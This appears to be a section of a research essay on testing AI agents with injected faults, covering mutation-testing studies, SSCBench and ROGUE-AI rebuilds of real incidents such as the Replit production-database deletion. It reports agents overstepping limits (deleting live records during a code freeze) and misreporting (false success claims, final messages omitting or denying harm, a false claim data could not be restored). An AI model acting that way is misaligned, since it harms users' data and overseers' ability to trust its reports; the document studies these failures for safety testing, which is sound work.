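Most mutants don't resemble any real bug. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real bugs in the study. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) found that about 2% of detectable mutants led to tests that exposed a real bug. These results are compatible with the 73%, because a bug counts as coupled if even one mutant among hundreds matches it. But a mutation score averages over all the mutants, so it mostly reflects those that don't resemble real bugs.

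Papadakis and colleagues found that, among test suites of the same size, mutation score correlated only weakly with the detection of real bugs. But the suites with the highest scores found significantly more real bugs than random suites of that size. Mutants were therefore useful as targets for people writing tests, even though the difference in score between two ordinary suites was a poor predictor of which would find more real bugs.

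Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to holding the size of the test set constant. Developers don't draw a set number of tests at random, and meeting a more demanding testing goal normally takes more tests, so fixing the number removes part of the goal's benefit. The objection seems right for a developer deciding what to aim for, but someone with a fixed testing budget still needs to know which tests find the most bugs for the same effort.

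Easy and redundant faults also distort comparisons. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, compared eight methods for ordering tests so that failures appear early. On average, the methods performed about 20% better on mutants than on real bugs. After the researchers removed trivial and duplicate mutants, the methods performed about 3% worse on mutants than on real bugs. Even then, the best method on mutants was not always the best on real bugs. The many runtime errors in AgentRobustBench can similarly skew its overall score.

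The most recent evidence concerns tests written by language models. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, collected 101,123 tests from 11 models, running two of the models both with and without extended reasoning. Across these 13 configurations, the correlation between mutation score and detection of real bugs was 0.86 or 0.62, depending on how they combined the suites. With so few data points, even the higher figure is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.6 to 0.96. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was weak. Mutation scores might therefore help a company choose a model to write its tests, but not identify which of that model's suites will miss a bug.

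These results come from models that had been given correct code. When the code already contained the bug, the share of the code that the tests ran no longer indicated whether they would find the bug. Mutation scores could not be used, because they require tests that pass on the starting program. In one case, the code wrongly treated two copies of the text "abc" as different because they were stored in different formats. The model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required the two copies to be different.

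### Faults copied from the field

Engineers who test whether a system survives bugs in its components have another reason to want realistic faults, because they hope to learn how the system will behave after release. *Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, describes how to derive such faults from 668 bugs that developers fixed after releasing 12 open-source programs.

The researchers sorted the bugs into broad classes, such as wrong assignments and faulty algorithms, and then recorded whether something in the code was missing, wrong or superfluous. Finally, they described each kind of bug precisely enough for a program to reproduce it. Code was missing in 64% of the bugs and superfluous in only 3%. One common type, with 80 bugs, was a missing "if" condition together with the statements that depend on it. To imitate this bug, an injector finds a suitable "if" in working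 code and deletes it along with its dependent statements. A rule for making such a change is called a fault operator. According to *Definition of Software Fault Emulation Operators*, a small set of operators can imitate a wide range of common programming mistakes.

The proportions were similar to those in an earlier study of IBM software by Christmansson and Chillarege (1996). Faulty algorithms, for instance, made up 40% of the open-source bugs and 43% of IBM's. Duraes and colleagues take this as evidence that the proportions hold for programs in general, although 249 of their 668 bugs came from one text editor, Vim. They had no data on timing faults and assumed that the specification was correct.

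A realistic type of fault can still be unrealistic in a particular part of a program. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, reasoned that bugs in released software are the ones that testing missed. They injected faults with these field-derived operators into three real systems and ran the systems' existing tests. The tests consistently caught up to 72% of the faults, so developers would probably have removed similar bugs before release. The share varied with the part of the program that received the fault.

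*IBIR* (Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2020) uses bug reports to choose where to inject faults. It finds code whose wording resembles a report, then applies common bug fixes in reverse. With 100 injected faults for each of 157 real bugs, it produced at least one fault coupled to the real bug in 36% of cases. The same number of ordinary mutants, scattered across the whole project, did so in under 1%. Because the tool was given a report of each bug it imitated, the result supports using reports to reproduce known failures but is much weaker evidence that the tool would anticipate unreported ones.

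Agent testers usually falsify a tool's output rather than change its code. Software engineers use the same shortcut, and Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) examined how realistic it is in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*. They planted bugs based on ones found in deployed software inside three widely used libraries and recorded the errors that reached the programs calling them. When a buggy library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted some of the program's data too. An injector that returned only the error code would not have reproduced that corruption.

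A wrapper that reports a failed booking change without touching the airline's database has the same weakness. The parallel is imperfect because a library shares memory with the program that calls it, while an agent and a booking service exchange messages. The "actual" errors in the study also came from planted bugs, not from failures users had encountered.

### Rules and language models compared on OpenStack

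Language models can now write faults that fit the surrounding code, without an engineer defining an operator for each type of fault. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, compared this approach with ProFIPy, a rule-based injector. They trained two code models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, on 5,007 real bugs from Python projects. They injected faults from both models and ProFIPy into OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, in 122 runs, with one fault per run.

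Each run created a virtual machine, attached storage to it, wrote and read data, rebooted the machine and deleted everything. The researchers recorded error responses and warnings in the logs, tested whether the machine and its storage worked, and checked whether the faulty code had run. All three injectors had placed faults in the same 37 functions, and these caused visible failures about equally often, with 19 for ProFIPy, 18 for DeepSeek-Coder and 22 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The types of failure differed between injectors, most clearly in the 20 shared functions of Nova, the service that runs virtual machines.

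| Outcome in the 20 Nova functions | ProFIPy | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service crashed at start-up | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| An operation reported success but its result was unusable | 7 | 2 | 4 |

With so few functions, chance could account for some of these differences. If the differences are real, training on escaped bugs did not make the models' faults behave like escaped bugs. Almost any test would catch a fault that stops a service from starting, so by the standard of the 2013 study it is a poor imitation of a bug that reaches users. Silent failures could more plausibly reach users. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues note elsewhere that faults in operational systems cause wrong data as well as outages.

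The choice of model also affected the kind of failure produced. At the Nova locations where both models had injected a fault, they produced the same kind of failure only 55% of the time. This is a reason for caution about *AgentPerturb*, in which a single language model chose and wrote the perturbations. De Rosa and colleagues compared the injectors only with one another, on an old release of OpenStack, so we can't tell from their study which injector produces failures most like those that cloud operators see.

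### Damaged photographs and new photographs

Image recognition resembles agent testing more closely than software testing does in one respect, because its artificial faults test a trained model rather than a set of tests. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a test set made by adding 15 kinds of artificial damage to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The damage includes noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Software can produce any number of such images, and the correct label stays the same, just as the correct result does when a tester rewords an agent's instruction.

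Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether models that cope with artificial damage also cope with changes that arise naturally. Their natural tests included newly collected photographs, video frames and pictures of objects in unusual positions. They evaluated 204 models. Because accurate models tend to do better on everything, they measured how far each model exceeded expectations:

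$$\rho(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big)$$

Here Acc_orig is model f's accuracy on the original test, Acc_shift is its accuracy on the changed images, and β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy usually reach on the changed images. Suppose ordinary models that score 75% on the original test score 63% on new photographs, and a model trained to withstand noise gets the same two scores. Its ρ for new photographs is zero, even if it scores 15 points higher than expected on noisy images.

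Robustness to artificial damage often carried over to natural changes little or not at all. The main exception among the techniques tested was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the performance gap in place.

Later work narrowed the conclusion. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found that training on artificially altered images did help with real blurry photographs and artistic renditions of objects, but not with some other changes, such as the country where a photograph was taken. The artificial alterations mainly affect texture and fine detail, so they helped where the real change affected these too.

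CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, later narrowed the accuracy gap between original and natural test sets by up to 75%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) attributed this mainly to the variety of its training images. These models are old, but comparisons of agents also need to adjust for ordinary accuracy.

### Whether agents meet the same conditions

Mutation testing plants bugs to evaluate a program's tests, while an agent suite injects faults to evaluate the agent itself, so the 73% isn't the chance that an agent suite will reveal a real failure. The comparable question for agents is whether a version that handles the injected fault better also handles the real one better.

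That is most plausible when both faults require the same response, as with blur. A brief timeout in a flight search meets this condition if the agent gets the same message as in the test. Small tests of transfer between perturbation types, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, are consistent with this but were done only in the laboratory.

The fault must also be one that gets past existing defences. If the airline's harness repeats a failed search three times, the agent will rarely see a brief timeout. Injecting a timeout directly into the agent's input is then like planting a bug that ordinary tests would have caught. The tester should inject the fault where the harness's retries can act on it first, and see what still reaches the agent.

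Software researchers could also rely on tests that give the same result every time. Just and colleagues removed unstable tests from their automatically generated suites until each suite had passed five times in a row. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time would pass five runs in a row only about a third of the time, so the same filter would discard most such tasks. Agent testers have to keep the variable tasks and estimate success rates from many runs.

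A planted bug takes effect when the program runs the line containing it under the right conditions. Whether an agent encounters a fault can depend on what the model does. If the airline's fare-rules tool returns outdated rules, an agent that never calls it will pass the test, perhaps by guessing. De Rosa and colleagues recorded whether each faulty function ran, and an agent test suite likewise needs to record whether each faulty tool was called. Failures at the boundary between model and harness are harder to locate. For example, if a new model stopped putting backticks in its commit messages, the Gemini-CLI failure would disappear while the faulty code remained.

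Agents are furthest from meeting these conditions when the instruction causes the failure. The software studies knew what the correct program should do, either from the developers' fix or by assuming that the specification was right, but they still had no good operators for wrong algorithms and mistaken specifications. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, violated constraints and misread intentions were the two most common symptoms. People may reasonably disagree about what a customer wants when she writes "sort out my Friday flight", and the tester has to settle that before scoring anything. A language model that writes both the vague request and the answer key can build the same misreading into both, much as the models did when they treated buggy code as correct.

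Agent developers also lack a public collection of fixed failures like the one Just and colleagues built. A company could start its own by saving the versions of its agent from before and after each repair of a real failure, along with everything needed to rerun them. It would then run its perturbation suite on both versions. If the repaired version did better on a particular perturbation, and versions with unrelated changes did not, that would be evidence that the perturbation is coupled to the real failure. This would be expensive because an agent's results vary from run to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 72% to 80%, the company would need about 440 runs of each version.

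## Checking that a laboratory failure means what it seems to mean

Even when an injected timeout has an exact counterpart in the airline's logs, the test can mislead if the timeout occurs where real ones rarely do, lasts far longer, or interrupts a customer conversation unlike any real one. Sometimes the agent isn't responsible for the recorded failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the raw text of 58 published failures of Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the component that coordinates the others, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In the labels published with these runs, human annotators mostly blamed a different component.

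### Where in the run the fault strikes

MCP-Injector and the runtime-error tests in AgentRobustBench both start their faults at the first tool call. At that point every agent has the same instruction, the same tools and no earlier results, so earlier behavior can't explain differences in what the agents do next. Even an agent that would have finished after one call encounters the fault.

But a fault at the first call can't leave anything half done. If a payment fails after the airline's agent has cancelled the old flight, the customer may have no seat. At the first call, the agent also has nothing to compare a false result with, and the harness has no long conversation to shorten. By the sixth call, the agent might notice that a departure time contradicts an earlier lookup. To cover these cases, the airline could inject the same timeout at the first call, just after the cancellation, and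 near the end of the run.

The rule for timing faults can have unintended effects. Kraishan allowed faults to occur once the number of tool calls reached half the number of user messages. Because agents usually make more calls than users send messages, the median fault occurred at step 3, and 42% occurred at step 1 or 2. The median timeout occurred at step 2, but the median missing-tool fault occurred at step 5, because a missing tool has no effect until the agent tries to use it. This later timing could explain part of the harm from missing tools, although renamed parameters took effect just as late and did much less harm.

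Errors that nobody injected also tend to start early. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed benchmark runs in full and mark where each error began. The median was 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible much later. Because errors make runs longer, this figure is weaker support for early injection than it seems to be. An error at step 5 of a ten-step task is halfway through, but if the agent then repeats itself until step 28, the same error is at 18%. Most of these errors also differed in kind from injected ones. In 71 runs, the error began in the agent's own plans, evidence or memory, and in only 10 did it begin at the interface with its tools.

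### How many faults strike, and for how long

Two agents tested with the same settings can receive very different numbers of faults. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, runs with one agent framework averaged 8.6 faults, compared with 2.3 and 1.8 for the other two. Part of the difference in their scores may therefore come from the number of faults rather than how well each framework handles them. About 12% of the runs meant to contain faults had none, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. When these runs are excluded, the fall in the average score grows from 60% to 67%.

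When faults strike each call at random, as in *ReliabilityBench*, an agent that makes extra calls to check its work encounters more faults. If faults in deployment also strike calls independently, checking has the same disadvantage there. But if they come as outages, ten calls in the same minute will usually all succeed or all fail, and the test exaggerates the disadvantage.

How long faults last can also distort their mix. Temporary faults made up almost 9% of the mix that Iannillo and colleagues programmed, but only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred. A permanent fault occurred again at every later call, while an intermittent one, once selected, would occur fewer than 0.5 times on average. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about temporary faults.

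A short fault can make a remedy look better than it is. Mazumder and Lia change a single response, so a retry normally reaches a working tool. This helps explain why automatic retries worked so well against timeouts in their tests. The result confirms that the retry code works, but the retries might still fail in a three-minute outage. Mazumder and Lia also inject only one fault per run. A second fault may have a different effect from the first, as in recovery measurements cited by Jarmak, where the effect changed over successive failures.

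### What the agent could have known

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to change her flight. The injected fault blocks the change, but the tool still reports success. In one run, the agent tells her that the flight has changed and only then reads the reservation, which shows the old flight. In another, the agent reads the unchanged reservation first and still tells her that the flight has changed. A grader that looks for the false statement would score both runs the same, but the agent ignored evidence it had only in the second run.

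*SSCBench*, published in October 2026, uses this example to separate the two situations. If T_E is the step at which contradicting evidence reaches the agent, and T_S is the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, then

$$\text{evidence is}\ \begin{cases}\text{in time} & \text{if } T_E < T_S\\ \text{late} & \text{if } T_S < T_E < \infty\\ \text{absent} & \text{if } T_E = \infty\end{cases}$$

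The benchmark has 120 cases from the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, 30 for each of four faults. The researchers accepted a case only if an agent could find the contradicting evidence in time with its ordinary tools. They tested two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and injected a fault only into tasks that the same model had completed without one. They repeated the runs on three of the models, for a total of 1,191 faulted runs. The main results use the first run of each case.

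| Fault | Contradicting evidence | Evidence in time | Agent relied on the false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | The outbound flight in the same response | 149 of 149 runs | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | The payment identifier in the same response | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | The product record, once the agent can match it to the item | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 (without control cases) |
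| Success reported for a blocked change | A later reading of the reservation | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

In 101 of the runs in the last row, the agent relied on the false report. It eventually saw the unchanged reservation in 44 of those runs, but only in 17 did it see it in time. The pattern is clearer when the runs where the agent didn't rely on the report are included.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
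|---|---|---|
| Before using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The overall failure rate of 72% combines a 30% rate in runs where the agent had looked in time with a 100% rate in the rest. An agent that hasn't looked has little reason to doubt a success message, so the 84 failures in the second group show that agents didn't check, not that they disregard evidence. A harness that rereads the reservation after every change would give those agents the evidence they lacked, but it wouldn't help an agent that ignores what it reads.

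DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra relied on the false report in every run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation, while GPT-5.6-Terra usually saw it after making the false claim. GPT-5.6-Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report in only one. In 11 of 89 groups of runs, the timing of the evidence changed between repetitions with the same model and case.

Small details of the test environment greatly affected the agents' behavior. The researchers compared 115 pairs of runs, with and without a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back. Without the cue, the number of runs in which agents read it back fell from 61 to 18, and none of those 18 did so in time. The number in which they relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. If the airline's real tools lack such a cue, a test that includes it will make the agent look far more careful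 than it would be in deployment.

An agent's final message can also hide an earlier error. By the end of the run, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late had stopped endorsing the false report, while only 3 of the 17 agents that saw it in time but relied on the report anyway had done so. A grader that read only the last message would pass most of the late group, even though the customer might already have cancelled a hotel because of the first message.

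Automatic labelling is least reliable when no evidence appears. An adapted version of AgentRx, the labelling method by Barke and colleagues, identified about 90% of cases of reliance when the evidence arrived, whether early or late, but only 9% when it never arrived. A company that used this method to count failures would miss most of the cases in which its agent failed to check.

Wang and colleagues found that agents also overlook evidence of errors that nobody injected. In 72% of their 95 failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. But a labeller who knows that a run failed can spot a contradiction more easily than an agent in the middle of the task. The study also included no successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents act on such evidence.

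### Who plays the user

Tests of customer-service agents usually have a language model play the customer, as *SSCBench* does. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind AgentRobustBench) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people, but lower with the four models built specially to imitate people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those models' poor instruction-following rather than their realism.

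The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. In one task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself with just a name and postcode and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished the same task in three. The real gap may be wider than measured, because the study used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly, and this filter could also remove some of the confusion that real customers bring. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

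Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person carried out four retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent, from a pool of 18. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. They measured the error of the simulation as

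$$E = \sum_i w_i\,\left|h_i - s_i\right|$$

where h_i and s_i are the success rates with human and simulated users at level i, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. Their average success rate was 45.2%, compared with 50% in simulation.

Simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 39%. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, and after five failures the measured rate can only rise. Chance selection has the opposite effect on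 the easiest tasks. It can't easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, although that result covers only three tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that simulation usually inflates success rates, except possibly on the hardest tasks.

The simulation error also depends on who the real users are. Among US participants, the agent succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the agent's success from 67.0% to 75.9%, more than the eight points the airline's agent lost to timeouts.

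Simulated users also change the apparent cause of failures. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. In the conversations with people, the user was the sole cause of 62.2% of failures. A team that tested only with simulated users might therefore work on the agent's execution when the real problem is helping customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

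The score may not match what people consider a success. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged 71% of the conversations that τ-bench marks as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marks as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The participants aren't always right, since a satisfied customer may not know that the agent broke the airline's rules. But automatic scores can also be badly wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in a benchmark.

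Better prompts haven't yet solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, these instructions made it more like people in some ways, such as politeness, but less like them overall, and its error in predicting success grew from 18 to 29 points. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Neither study of users injected tool faults, so we don't know whether helpful simulated customers also make it easier for agents to recover from such faults.

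### What to record with every result

- **The fault:** the exact text the agent received, where the fault entered, and evidence that it made a difference. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), for example, misdirects a call only to a tool that behaves differently from the intended one.
- **Timing:** the number of the call, and what the agent had already changed by then.
- **Frequency:** the rule for injecting faults and the number each run actually received, including runs with none.
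- **Duration:** how many calls or seconds the fault lasted, and whether a retry could clear it.
- **Evidence:** what could have revealed the fault, whether the agent saw it before acting, and any cue that prompted it to look.
- **The user:** the model and prompt, or who the people were and how the researchers selected them.
- **The baseline:** the results of repeated runs without faults, with crashes of the harness or model provider counted separately.
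- **Signs of recognition:** any remark by the agent that it might be in a test.

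## Rebuilding reported incidents as controlled tests

A tester can also start from a past failure and rebuild the conditions that led to it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, published in November 2026, does this for public reports of agents that deleted data, sent money to the wrong place or published private files. Its method, ROGUE-AI, recreates the agent's surroundings offline and runs several models there. It then repeats the runs in a matched control, a copy that is identical except that it lacks the suspected cause. Language models do most of the searching, building and reviewing, and rebuilding and running one incident costs about $3.28.

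### Checking the report first

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the edited episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarized the story under a headline that stated the agent's role as fact, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown. TV4's programme director then blamed human error and a failed backup, but *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that the director's wording did not fully rule out AI involvement. Five days after the first story, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found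 human error and no AI involvement.

Rebuilding the incident as a test could not have corrected this story. If a tester had given an agent access to a server full of video projects and asked it to free some space, some model might well have deleted the season. The tester would then have taken that as support for an event that, according to TV4, never happened. TV4 isn't a neutral party, but in its account no agent made a decision that a test could reproduce.

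ROGUE-AI therefore begins by comparing each report with the most detailed source available, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's account. Of 253 reports, 168 matched their sources and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources, including the one about the television series.

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for rebuilding. In these, an action the agent chose had caused the harm, and a tester could reproduce it without training a model. The rules exclude failures of the vendor's own infrastructure, so a case like the Claude Code bug would not qualify.

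Only 72 of the 199 incidents caused harm in real use. Most of the others were attacks that researchers had demonstrated or events in vendors' own evaluations. Of the 72, 62 involved no attacker. The agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a configuration file that pointed to the live system. Data loss was the most common harm (32 of 72). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a drastic step that a human process would have checked or limited (21). Reporting bias affects all these shares, but they are still a reason to test agents on hazards that nobody planted.

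### Writing the claim and building the control

The next step is to write the report as a causal claim that an agent doing task T in environment E takes action a*, which causes harm h because hazard H is present. The hazard is whatever part of the environment is blamed in the report.

A builder then makes two versions of the environment, one with the hazard and a control without it. The control keeps the cue that makes the action attractive, so the agent still has a reason to take it. Each model runs several times in both versions. After each run, a program inspects the files, database rows and sent messages, rather than the agent's own account, to determine whether the harm occurred. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful runs, the final message omitted or denied the harm.

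For a model M, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

where *do* means that the tester puts the hazard in place or removes it, instead of observing where it happens to occur. If an agent caused harm in 8 of 20 runs with the hazard and 1 of 20 without it, the estimate would be 35 percentage points. This is the same quantity as f_k − g_k in the earlier discussion of exposure, with the hazard as condition k.

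The researchers set five conditions for a valid rebuild.

| Condition | What it requires | How the researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour causes the harm when the hazard is present | A script that acts recklessly has to trigger the harm check |
| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour causes the harm in the control | The reckless script has to finish the control without harm |
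| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | A program compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard | A model from another vendor walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from a source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | The builder ties each element to a sentence in the report |

The first three make the difference in harm rates an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that rebuild. The other two determine whether the rebuilt hazard matches the one in the report.

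The second condition also largely guarantees a control rate near zero, because even a reckless agent should be unable to cause the harm in the control. A low rate is evidence that nothing else in the rebuild caused the harm, but it is weak evidence that the agents are careful. To find out what drew an agent towards the action, the tester also needs a control that removes the cue, and 73 of the 108 replications have one.

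### The Replit deletion

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database that Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, had built on the platform. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. According to SaaStr, Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live customer data.

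ROGUE-AI puts current models in a similar position, though it doesn't test Replit's product. The user reports that a search function in a demo application is broken, and the agent's instructions include a code freeze. The tests and the live site share a database, as documented in a README file, and setting up the tests recreates the table of executives. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore deletes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

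Across five models, agents wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs, but the models differed greatly. GPT-5.6-Luna kept the records in all 6 of its original runs and in 60 repeats, so its true deletion rate in this rebuild is probably below about 5%. In the published comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol kept them in all three runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost them in one of three, so most of the deletions probably came from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither lost any records in three runs.

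The rebuilt action differs slightly from the reported one. According to Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, the agent saw empty query results and ran a command that pushes a new structure to the database, which dropped every table. In that account, the agent wasn't running tests. The agent's own explanation also mentions unauthorized commands and empty results, but it is weak evidence because the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin later found Replit couldn't guarantee that a unit test would leave a database intact. The rebuilt mechanism is therefore plausible, even if it didn't cause the reported deletion.

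Running tests during a freeze can seem harmless, but pushing a new database structure plainly breaks the freeze. An agent could avoid one mistake and still make the other.

Replit responded with the same change that the control makes. According to its documentation, agent sessions now connect to a separate development database, and the agent can't modify the production one. But when the user publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database, including table deletions, to the production database. The rebuild has no publishing step, so its 15 clean control runs don't test whether live data could still disappear that way.

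### What the 108 replications found

The researchers sorted the eligible incidents into 38 classes by setting and cause, such as coding agents that act on the wrong target. They rebuilt at least one incident from each class, starting with the best documented. This produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. They ran each model three times in every version.

| Model | Harm in all 108 replications | Harm in the 48 without an attacker | Harm in the controls |
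|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 25% | 24% | 0% to 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 0% |

None of these models is as recent as GPT-6 Astra, which *SWE-Shift* tested. A later test added Claude Sonnet 5.5, but a safety filter blocked it on 30 of the replications and a setup error excluded another 15. On the remaining 63, it caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. The newer model still made some of the reported mistakes, though apparently fewer than most of the others.

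The researchers reproduced the reported harm in 96 of the 108 replications (89%). Only 57 of those came from the five models in the main runs.

| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five models caused the harm in the main runs | 57 |
| Only older or weaker models caused it, with no change to the rebuild | 23 |
| A model caused it in later rounds, after further work on the rebuild | 16 |
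| No model caused it | 12 |

A replication counts as reproduced if at least one run is harmful. The causal claim has a stricter standard, which requires a statistically significant difference between the two versions after correcting for the number of tests. Of the 57 replications, 32 met this standard, 23 did not, and two had no control. Because the test pools the five models, a supported result may not apply to each of them, as the Replit runs show.

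The 23 cases that only older or weaker models reproduced may be mistakes that newer models no longer make. In one reported incident, an agent mistook the unit of a payment and transferred $441,000. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the mistake, but GPT-5.6-Luna didn't in 60 extra runs. For the 16 cases reproduced later, the researchers mostly gave agents more turns or restored product details missing from the reports. The controls received the same changes, which guards against simply making harm easier. Still, a single harmful run counts as a reproduction, so each new round gives the models another chance to produce one.

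Seven of the 12 failed rebuilds involved destructive actions or cloud operations. The incident reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the builders had to guess the earlier conversation and tool results. These failures don't refute the reports, because even if all 15 runs of a rebuild end without harm, its true harm rate could be as high as 20%.

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. The choice of model can still matter, because the 2% reflects how much the models' averages differ, and two models with similar averages can fail on different incidents. In 39 of the 108 replications, some of the five models caused harm and others didn't.

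### Testing possible remedies

Once a rebuild reliably produces the harm, a tester can change one thing at a time and see what prevents it. For each model, the researchers did this with the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most often, most of which involved no attacker. Some of the changes apply to only some of these replications.

| Change | Harm rate, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
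| None | 85% to 98% |
| An irrelevant note after each tool result | 83% to 98% |
| A note that names the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note that names the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| The existing rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the most effective kind of note warned that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs with this kind of note. The irrelevant note was the same length, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement.

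The people who wrote these warnings already knew what would go wrong, so the experiment supports adding a warning about a known hazard but can't show how an agent would handle a hazard that nobody has identified. Agents rarely identified the hazards themselves. According to a language-model judge, the agent's text didn't name the hazard before the harmful step in any of the 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of those runs, a tool result had revealed the hazard before the agent acted, so in *SSCBench*'s terms the evidence arrived in time.

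### What a rebuild can't establish

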